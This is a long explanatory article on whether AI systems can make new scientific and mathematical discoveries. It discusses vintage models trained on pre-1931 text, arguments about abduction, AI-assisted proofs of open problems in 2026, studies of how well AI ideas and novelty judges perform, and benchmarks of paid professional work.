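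He and his foundation still do not regard high ARC-AGI scores as proof of artificial general intelligence, which they define as the ability to learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently. When OpenAI cited Astra's 99.9% score to announce that such intelligence had arrived, ARC Prize declined to endorse the claim. The next version of the benchmark, ARC-AGI-4, is due in early 2027 and will focus on what the organisers call the invention gap, which Faisal describes as tasks that require a new idea rather than the application of a known one.

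## Models trained only on old text

ARC Prize can hide its puzzles, but it can't control what developers train their models on. Researchers who train their own language model can restrict its training data. If all of that data dates from before 1931, the model cannot have memorised anything that people discovered or invented later, so any later idea can serve as a test. Old books, newspapers and patents are also far more varied than the formulas and letter strings used in earlier experiments with fully known data.

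Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed the most ambitious test of this kind at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. According to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he would train an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915. He would treat success as a sign of true artificial general intelligence.

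The 1911 cutoff makes the test easier than it sounds. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905, and by 1911 he had also argued in print that acceleration mimics gravity, the idea from which he developed general relativity. The training data for a model given everything published by 1911 would therefore include his first steps toward the theory. However, he wrote in German, so a training set limited to English might contain little of his work.

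### Python for a model from 1930

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe the largest "vintage" model they knew of, with 13 billion weights. They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals and court decisions. They chose that date because older works are out of copyright in the United States. They also trained a twin on modern web text, with the same design and amount of computation. The twin did better on standard tests, but about half the gap disappeared when they removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930. The two models did about equally well on basic language understanding and numeracy.

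Python dates from 1991, so it is a support shift for talkie. Levine and colleagues tested vintage and modern models on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises. They put a few other Python functions in the prompt as examples and counted a problem as solved if any of 100 attempts was correct. The vintage models did far worse than the modern ones, which were trained on code from the web, but the vintage models improved slowly and steadily with scale. Every correct solution they produced was either a one-line program, such as one that adds two inputs, or a small change to an example in the prompt.

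The most interesting solution was to a cipher problem. The prompt contains a function that encodes text with a shift of five, and the model must write the function that decodes it. These are the central expressions in the two functions:

```
encode:  ((ord(ch) + 5 - ord("a")) % 26) + ord("a")
decode:  ((ord(ch) - 5 - ord("a")) % 26) + ord("a")
```

Here `ord` gives a character's code number, which is 97 for "a" and 121 for "y", and `%` gives the remainder after division. To encode "y", the program calculates 121 + 5 − 97 = 29. The remainder after dividing by 26 is 3, and adding 97 gives 100, the code for "d". The vintage model copied the function and changed the first plus sign to a minus. Decoding "d" then gives 100 − 5 − 97 = −2. In Python, the remainder after dividing −2 by 26 is 24, and adding 97 gives 121, the code for "y".

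Levine and colleagues think this success suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It may, but a single problem, attempted up to 100 times, is weak evidence. The expression contains only three plus or minus signs, so a model that copied it and flipped one of them at random would be right a third of the time. The model was also lucky that the edit worked in this programming language. In some others, the remainder of −2 is −2, and the same edit would fail for the first five letters of the alphabet. A better test would use many pairs of functions and their inverses, with the necessary edit in a different place each time, and count how often the first attempt is right.

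At most, the notation was new. People used ciphers long before 1930, and they knew that counting back undoes a shift. The model recombined this old idea with a syntax it had seen only in its prompt. Still, memorised code cannot explain the result, although it might explain the same result from a modern model.

### Later facts in old books

A vintage model can pick up modern knowledge if modern text gets into its training data. This can happen when a library catalogue gives a modern document the wrong date, or when an old book has a modern introduction or footnotes. Levine and colleagues trained a classifier to find and remove documents with anachronistic phrases, but it missed some. An earlier version of talkie named Franklin Roosevelt as the American president in 1936 and listed his laws. The 13-billion-weight model Levine and colleagues released can also give some details of the Second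 World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, describe similar problems with TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion weights trained on a corpus of 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913. Nearly all of the text comes from books in Harvard's library, and the researchers had to remove ownership stamps, catalogue numbers and notes about donors. They also mention a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 that still produces the phrase "Digitized by Google".

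Researchers can check for leaks by measuring how improbable a model finds descriptions of later events:

surprise = −log₂(probability of the description) / length of the description in bytes.

For a description 100 bytes long, a rise in surprise from 1.0 to 1.2 bits per byte makes the text about a million times less probable (2²⁰). Levine and colleagues applied this measure to nearly 5,000 events from a *New York Times* feature. Talkie's average surprise rose after 1930, especially for events in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues found a similar rise for vintage models on 2,344 events, while the modern Llama 3.1 8B showed much less change. The cutoffs therefore mostly worked. But a few later texts could have leaked into the training data without noticeably changing the average. Even a few could ruin a test of discovery, because a single footnote explaining that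 gravity is the curvature of spacetime would give away the central idea of general relativity.

Transcription errors also hold these models back. Software has to transcribe every page from paper, and in talkie's copy of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* the word "green" appears as "^reen". Levine and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computation, a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions achieved only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer transcription models make fewer errors but sometimes insert modern facts. Talkie may therefore do worse than its twin partly because of errors in its training text, and not only because the text is old.

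Post-training can also bring back modern influence. Levine and colleagues made their first question-and-answer examples from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and other old reference works. They then used one modern Claude model to score talkie's answers and another as its partner in practice conversations. After this process, a smaller version of talkie wrote in listicles. Luo and colleagues were stricter, and required every word in TypewriterLM's practice answers, apart from common function words, to come from a source passage written before 1914.

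### Quantum theory from a model of 1900

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900 and tried to lead it to quantum theory and relativity. Zhang Jiaxin (2026) describes the results in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily* that draws on a feature in *Nature*.

Hla prompted the model with observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Blue light can do this to sodium even when it is dim, while red light cannot, however bright it is. In 1905 Einstein explained this by proposing that light arrives in packets, each with energy

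E = hf,

where f is the light's frequency and h is a constant. An electron needs about 2.3 electronvolts, a unit of energy, to escape from sodium. A packet of blue light has about 2.8 and a packet of red light about 1.8. Brighter red light delivers more packets, but none of them has enough energy.

The model once answered that light breaks up into a large number of independent pulses. This resembles Einstein's packets but lacks the link between energy and colour, without which the packets explain nothing. The model was trained on text from before 1900, so it could also have picked up the idea from the physicist George Stokes, who proposed in the 1890s that X-rays were made of independent pulses.

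Hla also gave the model Einstein's thought experiment about a lift. A passenger in a closed lift that accelerates through empty space feels pressed to the floor, just as on Earth. A beam of light crossing the lift appears to the passenger to bend downwards, because the floor is speeding up towards it. If no experiment inside the lift can distinguish acceleration from gravity, gravity must bend light too. The prompt supplied the most original part of the reasoning and left the model to work out what followed. Zhang Jiaxin reports that the model usually failed. It produced plausible language about physics, mostly by imitating old texts, but did not connect the phenomena or develop its occasional good ideas.

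Fluent period prose makes such answers hard to judge. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) describes a model of Classical Chinese that explains the internet in the language of Qing dynasty officials discussing manufacturing quotas, and Bitcoin in terms of ritual jade. The explanations are grammatically flawless but wrong. Nobody could work out what Bitcoin is from its name alone, so the example doesn't test whether a model can make discoveries, but it does show how easily one can produce confident nonsense. A reader who already knows about light packets may also read too much into a model's sentence about pulses. Hla's result would be more convincing if the model behind it rarely mentioned pulses when asked about other things.

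### How small these models are

Vintage models are much weaker than current ones, so their failures are poor evidence of what language models in general can do. The table uses Luo and colleagues' results on ARC, two sets of school science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI. Guessing would get about 25% of the questions right.

| Model | Latest training text | Weights | Easier questions | Harder questions |
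|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

GPT-1900 appears to be Hla's model. It scores above chance on the easier questions but not on the harder ones. Some questions cover things nobody knew in 1900, but a model this weak at school science was unlikely to discover quantum theory. Qwen3-4B, which is very small by current standards, scores far higher than talkie despite having less than a third as many weights.

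The supply of old text limits how far these models can improve. Talkie was trained on 260 billion tokens, less than 3% of the ten trillion or more that OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. They planned to release an intermediate model, at the level of GPT-3, in summer 2026, but their announcement still listed it as forthcoming in mid-September, and they do not seem to have released it since. Even that model would be a weak candidate for Hassabis's test, since GPT-3 could not solve any of the first ARC-AGI puzzles.

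Reinforcement learning might make up part of the difference, because it needs problems with checkable answers rather than more text. A physicist in 1911 could have set and marked thousands of problems in calculus and mechanics, and training on them need not reveal any later discoveries.

### Whether a language model could make Einstein's jump

In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues that size isn't the main obstacle. Zahavy accepts that a language model could do much of the work that led to general relativity but considers it "structurally incapable" of the crucial step. Einstein described that step as a jump from experience to axioms, the basic assumptions from which the rest of a theory follows by logic.

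Zahavy starts with three kinds of inference that the philosopher Charles Peirce distinguished.

| Inference | Starting point | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Rain wets the street, and it has rained | The street is wet |
| Induction | On many days it rained, and each time the street was wet | Rain wets the street |
| Abduction | Rain wets the street, and the street is wet | It has rained |

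Zahavy's first premise is that language models have mastered induction and are fast mastering deduction, but have no mechanism for abduction. This is hard to accept if abduction has its everyday sense of inferring a cause from a surprising result. A model does that when it reads an error message and finds the faulty line in a program. Zahavy's definition also includes inventing a new rule to explain the surprise, which is closer to what Einstein did. But induction also goes from observations to a rule, so this kind of abduction differs from it largely in starting from fewer observations. That makes it less plausible that models can do induction but are structurally incapable of abduction.

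Zahavy's next premise is that induction could not have produced general relativity, because there was almost no data to learn from. Newton's theory of gravity made extremely accurate predictions. The one known anomaly was a slight drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an undiscovered planet, Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no error to reduce. Zahavy also cites the transformer that learned wrong force laws from orbits.

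However, wrong predictions were not the only clue. In Newton's theory, a falling body's acceleration is

a = (gravitational mass / inertial mass) × g,

where gravitational mass determines how strongly gravity pulls on the body, inertial mass determines how strongly the body resists acceleration, and g is the strength of the gravitational field. Experiments had shown that the two masses are equal to within about one part in a billion, but Newton's theory gives no reason why. Zahavy treats this precision as a sign that the theory was in good health. It was also an enormous coincidence in need of an explanation, and Einstein explained it by treating gravity and acceleration as equivalent.

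Einstein had another clue in the conflict between two successful theories. Newton's gravity acts instantly across empty space, while James Clerk Maxwell's electromagnetism works through fields. Einstein could not accept that the universe ran on "two separate rulebooks", as the newsletter The Ruffian puts it in a commentary on Zahavy. Anyone who reads both theories can find the conflict, and Zahavy grants that an AI system searching the literature could plausibly do so. A lack of prediction errors would stop training from changing a model's weights, but not stop a trained model from reasoning about a contradiction in its prompt.

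Zahavy considers the reply that Einstein was compressing theories, even if he wasn't compressing data, because he replaced two sets of laws with one. He answers that Einstein tried and abandoned equations and had to use unfamiliar geometry, so his theory became more complicated before it became simpler. A system looking for simplicity might instead have added the hypothetical planet Vulcan to Newton's theory. This is a good objection to a system that accepts only immediate improvements, but a system can also keep several unfinished theories and compare them later.

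A further premise is that deduction cannot supply the axioms, because it has to start from them. Zahavy gives deduction plenty of credit otherwise. He thinks a modern language model with Einstein's physical assumptions of 1915 could plausibly derive the equations of general relativity:

Rᵢₖ − ½gᵢₖR = −κTᵢₖ.

The left side of Einstein's field equations describes the curvature of spacetime, and the right side describes the matter and energy that cause it. Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came very close to these equations by 1913, but rejected them because they wrongly thought the equations conflicted with Newton's law for weak gravity. They took two years to correct the mistake. Zahavy accepts that current AI systems could in theory find such an error by testing which assumptions to drop.

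That concession weakens the premise. A system does not have to deduce the right axioms if it can propose many and use deduction to reject those with false consequences. Some proposals can come from analogy, such as modelling gravity on Maxwell's fields, which Zahavy himself classes as deduction. The main difficulty is that there are too many possible axioms to test them all, so the system must guess well. How well it guesses has to be measured by experiment and cannot be inferred from the definition of an axiom.

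Finally, Zahavy argues that good guesses of this kind require physical simulation. Einstein imagined how it would feel to fall or accelerate, and Zahavy proposes giving AI systems world models, which simulate physical situations consistently and connect abstract symbols with sensory experience. But Einstein's use of this method does not show that other methods must fail. Max Planck proposed in 1900 that energy comes in discrete amounts because he was trying to justify a formula for heat radiation, and he had no sensory experience of quanta to draw on. The lift thought experiment can also be described in a paragraph of text. A world model might well help an AI system invent such experiments, but neither case shows that it needs one.

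### Discoveries after a modern cutoff

Researchers can get around the small size of vintage models by testing modern models on discoveries made after the modern models' training data ends. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026), language models had to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties, and changes to DNA that would produce a given pattern of gene regulation. All the answers dated from after the models' knowledge cutoffs, and a proposal counted only if it matched an answer exactly. The models found some of the answers. Uzunoglu and colleagues say that scientific discovery is often abductive, so on their view these results are evidence against Zahavy's first premise.

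The models made more discoveries when their training data contained more facts that appeared only once. The explanation comes from an old statistical result. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. In the same way, many one-off facts in a training set imply that many true facts are missing from it. A model whose probabilities reflect this will sometimes produce statements it has never seen, and some of those will be true. If a proportion γ of its plausible new statements are true, then

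discoveries / hallucinations = γ / (1 − γ).

Wrong answers from a model like Hla's do not prove that it cannot discover anything. A model that is right a tenth of the time still makes one discovery for every nine false statements, although someone must be able to pick out the right answers.

These discoveries are much more modest than general relativity. A new chemical formula has the same form as the formulas in the training data, and the researchers specified what properties it should have, whereas Einstein had to decide what needed explaining and then change the form of the theory. Sendhil Mullainathan, one of the researchers behind the orbit experiment, places an AI system's May 2026 disproof of an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős between the two. Zhang Jiaxin reports that Mullainathan called the disproof a real conceptual advance because the system introduced small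 new abstractions, though it also drew on ideas already in the mathematical literature.

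## New results in mathematics and science

Models trained only on old text are still too weak for a serious attempt at discovery. Current models are much stronger, and in 2026 they began to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. An open problem has no published solution, so a model that solves one can't be recalling the answer. It could still have changed a known proof slightly, recombined known methods or formed a new abstraction. Telling these apart takes experts who know the earlier literature well enough to recognise which steps were already in it.

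### How many problems, and of what kind

The most useful count comes from *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong that ranks open problems by how often research papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. The most famous of the 32 is the Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November with internal Claude models.

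Ranking problems by mentions makes it harder to pick only the ones that AI happened to solve. However, mentions measure how much attention a problem gets, not how hard it is. The count also doesn't measure how independently AI worked, because the recent wave includes problems that people solved with heavy AI assistance.

Published results leave out most of the failures. In October 2026, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems at once. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the company reported full solutions to 63% of them and solutions to special cases of another 27%. It had given its model about 4,000 problems in total, so the model fully solved roughly one in 17.

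Counterexamples, which a computer can sometimes find by trying many cases, do not seem to make up most of AI's results. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that they made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. In OpenAI's release, they made up 21%. A counterexample can also take a good deal of theory to find, as did the one to a conjecture by Paul Erdős.

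### Points one unit apart

Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A ten-by-ten grid with unit spacing has 180 such pairs, almost two per point. Longer distances within a grid do better. A point well inside a large grid has 12 others at a distance of exactly 5, because 5² equals both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size turns these distances into 1 and gives almost six pairs per point. By choosing distances that arise in more and more ways, Erdős reached about

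n^(1 + c/log log n)

pairs, where c is a constant. The extra exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and he conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved this with arrangements that have at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero.

Erdős's grid works because of how primes factor among numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. For example, 5 splits into (2 + i)(2 − i), and each prime that splits this way provides more steps of the same length. But there are only so many small primes, and larger ones need a larger grid, which cancels most of the gain. The model replaced these numbers with a series of richer number systems, in which the same small prime splits into more and more factors without the number of points growing too fast.

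Number theorists had known for decades that such systems exist. The new step was to apply them to a question about distances in the plane, which geometers had mostly studied with other tools. The disproof recombined existing ideas, but from distant fields, which fits Mullainathan's mixed judgement of it. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* cites work on the unit distance problem as evidence that AI can make "highly significant contributions to research mathematics".

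### Influential bits

The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture comes from quantum computing. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis wanted to know whether a quantum computer can answer yes-or-no questions about random data while reading exponentially less of it than an ordinary computer. They reduced this to a question about polynomials whose inputs are bits and whose value always lies between 0 and 1. The influence of a bit is the average squared change in the value when that bit flips. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), from the startup Physical Superintelligence, gives this example:

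f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃.

Flipping x₄ always changes the value by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping x₁ changes the value by 0.2, but only when x₂ is 1, so its influence is 0.02.

The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture is that some bit always has an influence of at least a fixed power of v/d, however many bits there are, where v is the variance of the polynomial's value and d is its degree, the largest number of bits multiplied together. If this is true, an ordinary computer can imitate a quantum one on most inputs by reading the most influential bit, then the most influential of the rest, and so on until the value hardly varies. The best previous general bound shrank exponentially as d grew. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (Turturean, 2026) proves a bound proportional to v^(5/2)/d⁶, which shrinks much more slowly. When d is 100, d⁶ is 10¹², while 2ᵈ is about 10³⁰.

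*Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026) explains the proof and traces its steps to earlier work. The proof's central concept is a certificate, a set of bits that settles the answer whatever the other bits are. In a majority vote among three people, two yes votes are a certificate for yes. A certificate for yes and a certificate for no must have a voter in common, because otherwise both outcomes could happen at once. So if small certificates are common on both sides, they must overlap a lot, and some voter must matter.

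A fractional certificate gives each bit a weight, so that any set of flips that changes the answer has a total weight of at least 1. If all three people vote yes, weights of ½ each are enough, because changing the outcome takes two flips. The cost of a certificate is the sum of its weights. The proof's main new result is an inequality for yes-or-no questions:

largest influence ≥ 4 × A₁ × A₀.

A₁ is the average of 1/cost over all inputs, counting inputs with the answer no as zero, and A₀ is the same average with yes and no swapped. In the three-person vote, ordinary certificates have cost 2 and half the inputs give each answer, so A₁ and A₀ are both ¼. The inequality guarantees an influence of at least ¼. The actual influence is ½, because a vote decides the outcome in the half of cases where the other two disagree.

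The proof applies this to a polynomial by testing whether its value is above some threshold. Inputs where the polynomial's value is close to the threshold have very large certificates. A bound based on the largest certificate would be useless, but one based on averages still works because there are few such inputs.

| Part of the proof | Already in the literature | New |
|---|---|---|
| Fractional certificates | The concept, and its link to the conjecture | Little |
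| Polynomials of low degree have cheap certificates | A bound proportional to d² | A separate proof with a slightly worse constant |
| Cheap certificates imply an influential bit | A version based on the most expensive certificate | The version based on averages |
| The argument underneath, which compares two determinants | A related lemma from 1990s-style combinatorics | Its extension to this problem |

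Shachar Lovett and Jiapeng Zhang linked certificates to the conjecture in 2023. They also proposed a plan for a full proof, but Blanc and colleagues describe a counterexample to the plan's central conjecture. The AI system therefore had to find a different statement to replace it. As far as Blanc and colleagues know, nobody had proved the inequality even for ordinary certificates.

They told PSI that the proof brought everything together "in a rather magical way". Turturean describes it more modestly as elementary, with steps inspired by other people's work. Aaronson is awestruck by the result but thinks people would very likely have found a proof given some more years (*Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, 2026). In August, Blanc and colleagues had proved an important special case of the result about quantum computers. *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture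 via the completion framework* (2026) then proved the conjecture by another route, which relies partly on an inequality from 2005.

These judgements are compatible. Most of the parts existed and the field was getting closer, but the proof also needed a new statement to connect them. It is partly a matter of description whether that statement was a recombination or a small new abstraction, because it related familiar ideas in a new way.

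### A familiar trick and a bizarre code

Experts have also found old and new ideas in OpenAI's October release. The mathematician Roman Sauer has a favourite trick, which replaces one kind of geometric space with an object from another field, ergodic theory. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he describes finding it in the model's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". He nevertheless calls both solutions "deeply creative". Human mathematicians also build careers on a few tricks, as he points out, so using a known method does not make a proof routine.

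The Unique Games Conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, it is hard to compute even a slightly better approximation than known methods give. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for much of her career, said that the model's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", in messages that her husband, Aaronson, quoted in *Shtetl-Optimized*. A code here is a way of writing information with enough redundancy that a few spot checks can reveal errors. This code is closer to a new abstraction than anything in the Aaronson-Ambainis proof. But Moshkovitz also complained that the paper used earlier results without explaining why known obstacles did not apply. She was writing on the night after the paper's release, and judgements of this kind may change once people understand the proofs.

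### Search and proof checking

A language model that rarely finds a proof in one attempt may still find one if it makes thousands. Without a reliable way to check the attempts, a mathematician would have to read thousands of plausible failures to find the few successes.

The proof assistant Lean can do much of this checking by verifying every step of a proof written in its formal language. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, because Lean would also accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. Leech and colleagues report that 42% of the October results came with complete Lean certificates. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

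Agents can divide up the search for a proof. PSI ran many copies of an unreleased Anthropic model in a harness that Turturean developed. Some copies looked for existing ideas, while others proposed new ones, combined and tested them, or supervised the work. Turturean chose the problem, and the system had a complete proof on the third day. It then improved the result twice. Aaronson says he does not know how much the harness contributed compared with the model.

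The model must be good at guessing which steps to try, because there are far too many possible proofs for search alone to succeed. Even a proof with only 100 steps and ten plausible choices at each would have 10¹⁰⁰ combinations. OpenAI's results also did not require an enormous search. Leech and colleagues estimate that each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro use, or very roughly $100 to $1,000 of computation.

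Some of the results also concern every possible method, so trying examples could not have established them. Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n³ steps by the school method, and researchers had spent decades reducing the exponent. In October, OpenAI proved that an exponent of 9/4 is achievable, and in November it proved that no algorithm can do better. Aaronson (2026) writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he had not expected proving a lower bound above 2 to be "all that much easier than P ≠ NP", the best-known question in computer science.

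### Whether imitation can lead to discovery

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in June 2026 that models trained by supervised learning cannot make discoveries. Supervised learning, which includes pretraining, adjusts a model to match the answers it is given. If a model predicted a better proof than the one in its training text, training would count the improvement as an error. Matching text also gives a model no direct way to test whether a new idea is true.

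One reply is that people who had new ideas wrote much of that text, so a model that predicts it well must to some extent model those people. Suppose a mathematics paper reads "The key idea is as follows", and the model has never seen the idea. To give the next sentence a high probability, the model would have to work out something close to the idea itself, so training on such papers could reward the ability to make discoveries.

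The reply shows that such learning is possible, but not that it happens. Few sentences contain a new idea, so a model can predict most text well and still fail on all of those that do. Papers also leave out most of the failed attempts that led to the result. And a model can predict what a process produces without learning the process. For example, the transformer that predicted orbits did so without finding Newton's law.

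The recent proofs do not settle the argument, because the leading models also go through reinforcement learning, and how much that contributes to their abilities is disputed. Even if Sutton is right about models trained only to imitate, his conclusion would not apply to the systems that found the proofs. Those systems can try an idea, find a mistake and try another, which gives them some of the feedback that imitation lacks. Sutton infers a limit from how a model learns, as Zahavy does in arguing that language models can't make Einstein's jump, so his argument can be wrong about the whole system even if it is persuasive about one stage of training.

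### New to mathematicians, or new to the model

The mathematician Elchanan Mossel objects that nobody can check whether an idea is new when a model's training data is secret. A lemma that looks original could come from lecture notes, a forgotten thesis or a paper in another field that uses different terms.

A language model that appears to solve an obscure problem may be recalling an existing solution. Thomas Bloom maintains a website listing problems that Erdős posed. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, but some had been solved years earlier without the site recording it.

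The objection is weaker for famous problems. Dozens of specialists had worked on the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, and they would probably have noticed a complete proof. But the objection still applies to individual steps of a proof. Specialists can say only that they have not seen a step before, and they have read far less than the model has. OpenAI published its prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the 372 problems, which makes the objection harder to investigate.

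The secrecy of the training data matters less for the Aaronson-Ambainis proof than it might seem. The system was designed to look for existing ideas, so the model did not need to have memorised them, and Turturean credits the researchers whose work inspired the steps. It is still unknown whether the averaged inequality was anywhere in the training data. Only the developer could search that data for the closest passages, much as Ruis and colleagues traced answers to influential documents in Cohere's training data.

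### Ideas that no program can check

Most sciences have no equivalent of Lean. A biologist may need months of experiments to find out whether a hypothesis is true, so researchers often ask experts to judge AI-generated ideas. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, did this with 6,749 scientists. They took recent papers in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, removed the authors' hypotheses, and gave the remaining puzzle and background to 26 language models. Each author rated five of the resulting hypotheses for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and for how willing they would be to adopt them.

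Average ratings were around the middle of the scale in every field and lowest in social science. Reasoning models produced a wider range of ideas than other models. But every model proposed null hypotheses, such as "this drug has no effect on sleep", less often than the scientists, who also did so infrequently. Bao and colleagues attribute this to the training data, because journals publish few null results. Null hypotheses are not difficult to state, so the models might propose more of them if asked to.

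The researchers were well placed to judge ideas about their own work, but they were not impartial. They were more willing to adopt ideas that resembled their own, even though they considered these less novel. A hypothesis's probability of being true mattered more than twice as much to them as its novelty. They rated no human ideas for comparison, so the scores do not show whether a colleague would have done better. Nobody tested the hypotheses, so a low rating could reflect a bad idea or an unfamiliar one.

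Using language models as judges would be much cheaper, but Bao and colleagues found that ratings from 2025 models agreed only weakly with the scientists'. The correlation was at most 0.35 on every measure, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A model they trained on the scientists' ratings did better. Given two biology hypotheses, it picked the one the scientist considered more novel 69% of the time. For comparison, two reviewers of the same conference papers agreed on which paper was better 61% of the time.

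*Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and several universities, tested how well six newer models judge the novelty of AI research ideas. The researchers collected papers whose originality reviewers had clearly praised or disputed. They also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 generate ideas, which they assumed to be less novel than the praised papers. The models then had to choose the more novel idea from each pair they were shown.

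Small changes to the prompt had large effects. One version mentioned that conference reviewers had found one idea in each pair novel and the other not, without revealing which. On pairs that included a generated idea, removing that sentence lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 52.6 percentage points and changed its verdict in 55.8% of cases. Opposite verdicts on the same pair cannot both be right, so the model made mistakes whether or not Sternlicht and colleagues labelled the ideas correctly.

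Giving the judges related papers helped surprisingly little. In one case, a judge correctly called an idea novel, but after seeing separate papers on its two main concepts, dismissed it as "a direct combination of existing ingredients". By that standard, the Aaronson-Ambainis proof would not be very novel either. In judging novelty, it is easier to find the ingredients in the literature than to decide whether anyone could have seen how to combine them.

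The study shows that these judges are unreliable. A computer science professor preferred the human idea in all 30 pairs they examined, including 25 that the best judge had got wrong. But the study is weak evidence of how original AI ideas can be, because Sternlicht and colleagues deliberately used an older model to generate them and gave it only a research area. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) found a related bias in which language models consistently rated research questions written by models as highly novel, while human experts disagreed. A company that uses one model to filter another's ideas could therefore end up with many that only look original.

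The contrast with mathematics does not prove that language models have worse ideas in other sciences. The hypotheses that scientists rated came from weaker models than the 2026 proofs did, and those models could not run experiments. The proofs are also the successes from a much larger number of attempts, whereas the scientists rated untested ideas. The model's first ideas on all 4,000 of OpenAI's problems might have impressed mathematicians much less than the proofs did.

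Comparing AI proposals with later research avoids some of the problems with ratings. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions well but were much worse at anticipating specific approaches. This comparison tests whether a model can predict where a field will go, which is useful for choosing projects. But it penalises originality, because a good idea that nobody published in 2026 would count as a miss.

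## How models perform on samples of paid work

Most office work produces something like a quotation, a floor plan or a spreadsheet, which a client or manager accepts or sends back. Since 2025, several groups have tested language models on samples of such work, and the best scores on the four main tests range from 21% to 74%. The tests differ in task length, instructions and grading, as well as in how familiar the tasks are to a model, so a low score isn't necessarily a failure to generalise.

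### Who chose the work and who graded it

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, covers 44 mostly digital occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment company must prepare a quotation from a price list. Other professionals compared models' work with a human expert's on 220 of the tasks, without knowing which was which. A model's score is the share of comparisons in which they judged its work better than the expert's or equally good.

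*Remote Labor Index*, a project of the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, mostly uses work that a client had bought. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected past projects from freelancers and kept 240, each with the brief, the input files and the freelancer's finished work. One brief asks for a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company, set to a voice recording. Three people judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI version as at least as good as the freelancer's.

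Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, co-led by a group at the University of California, Berkeley, has 122 tasks from 55 sub-industries. The tasks include laying out a circuit board and calculating legal fees from a billing register. A program compares each result with a hidden reference, and an agent passes only if it completes the whole task.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) tests models on tasks drawn from the US government's list of what each occupation does. The researchers kept the tasks on which GPT-4 estimated that a language model would cut the time needed by at least 10%, then wrote self-contained examples of each. People with experience of the job rated models' answers from 1 to 9, where 7 means just good enough to use without edits. The project covers more than 20,000 examples, but its first results come from about 3,000 tasks and 17,000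 ratings.

| Sample | Average human time | First score | Latest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 7 hours | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1, 2025) | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro, February 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | 29 hours | 2.5% (Manus, October 2025) | 21.25% (Claude Opus 5.5, October 2026) |
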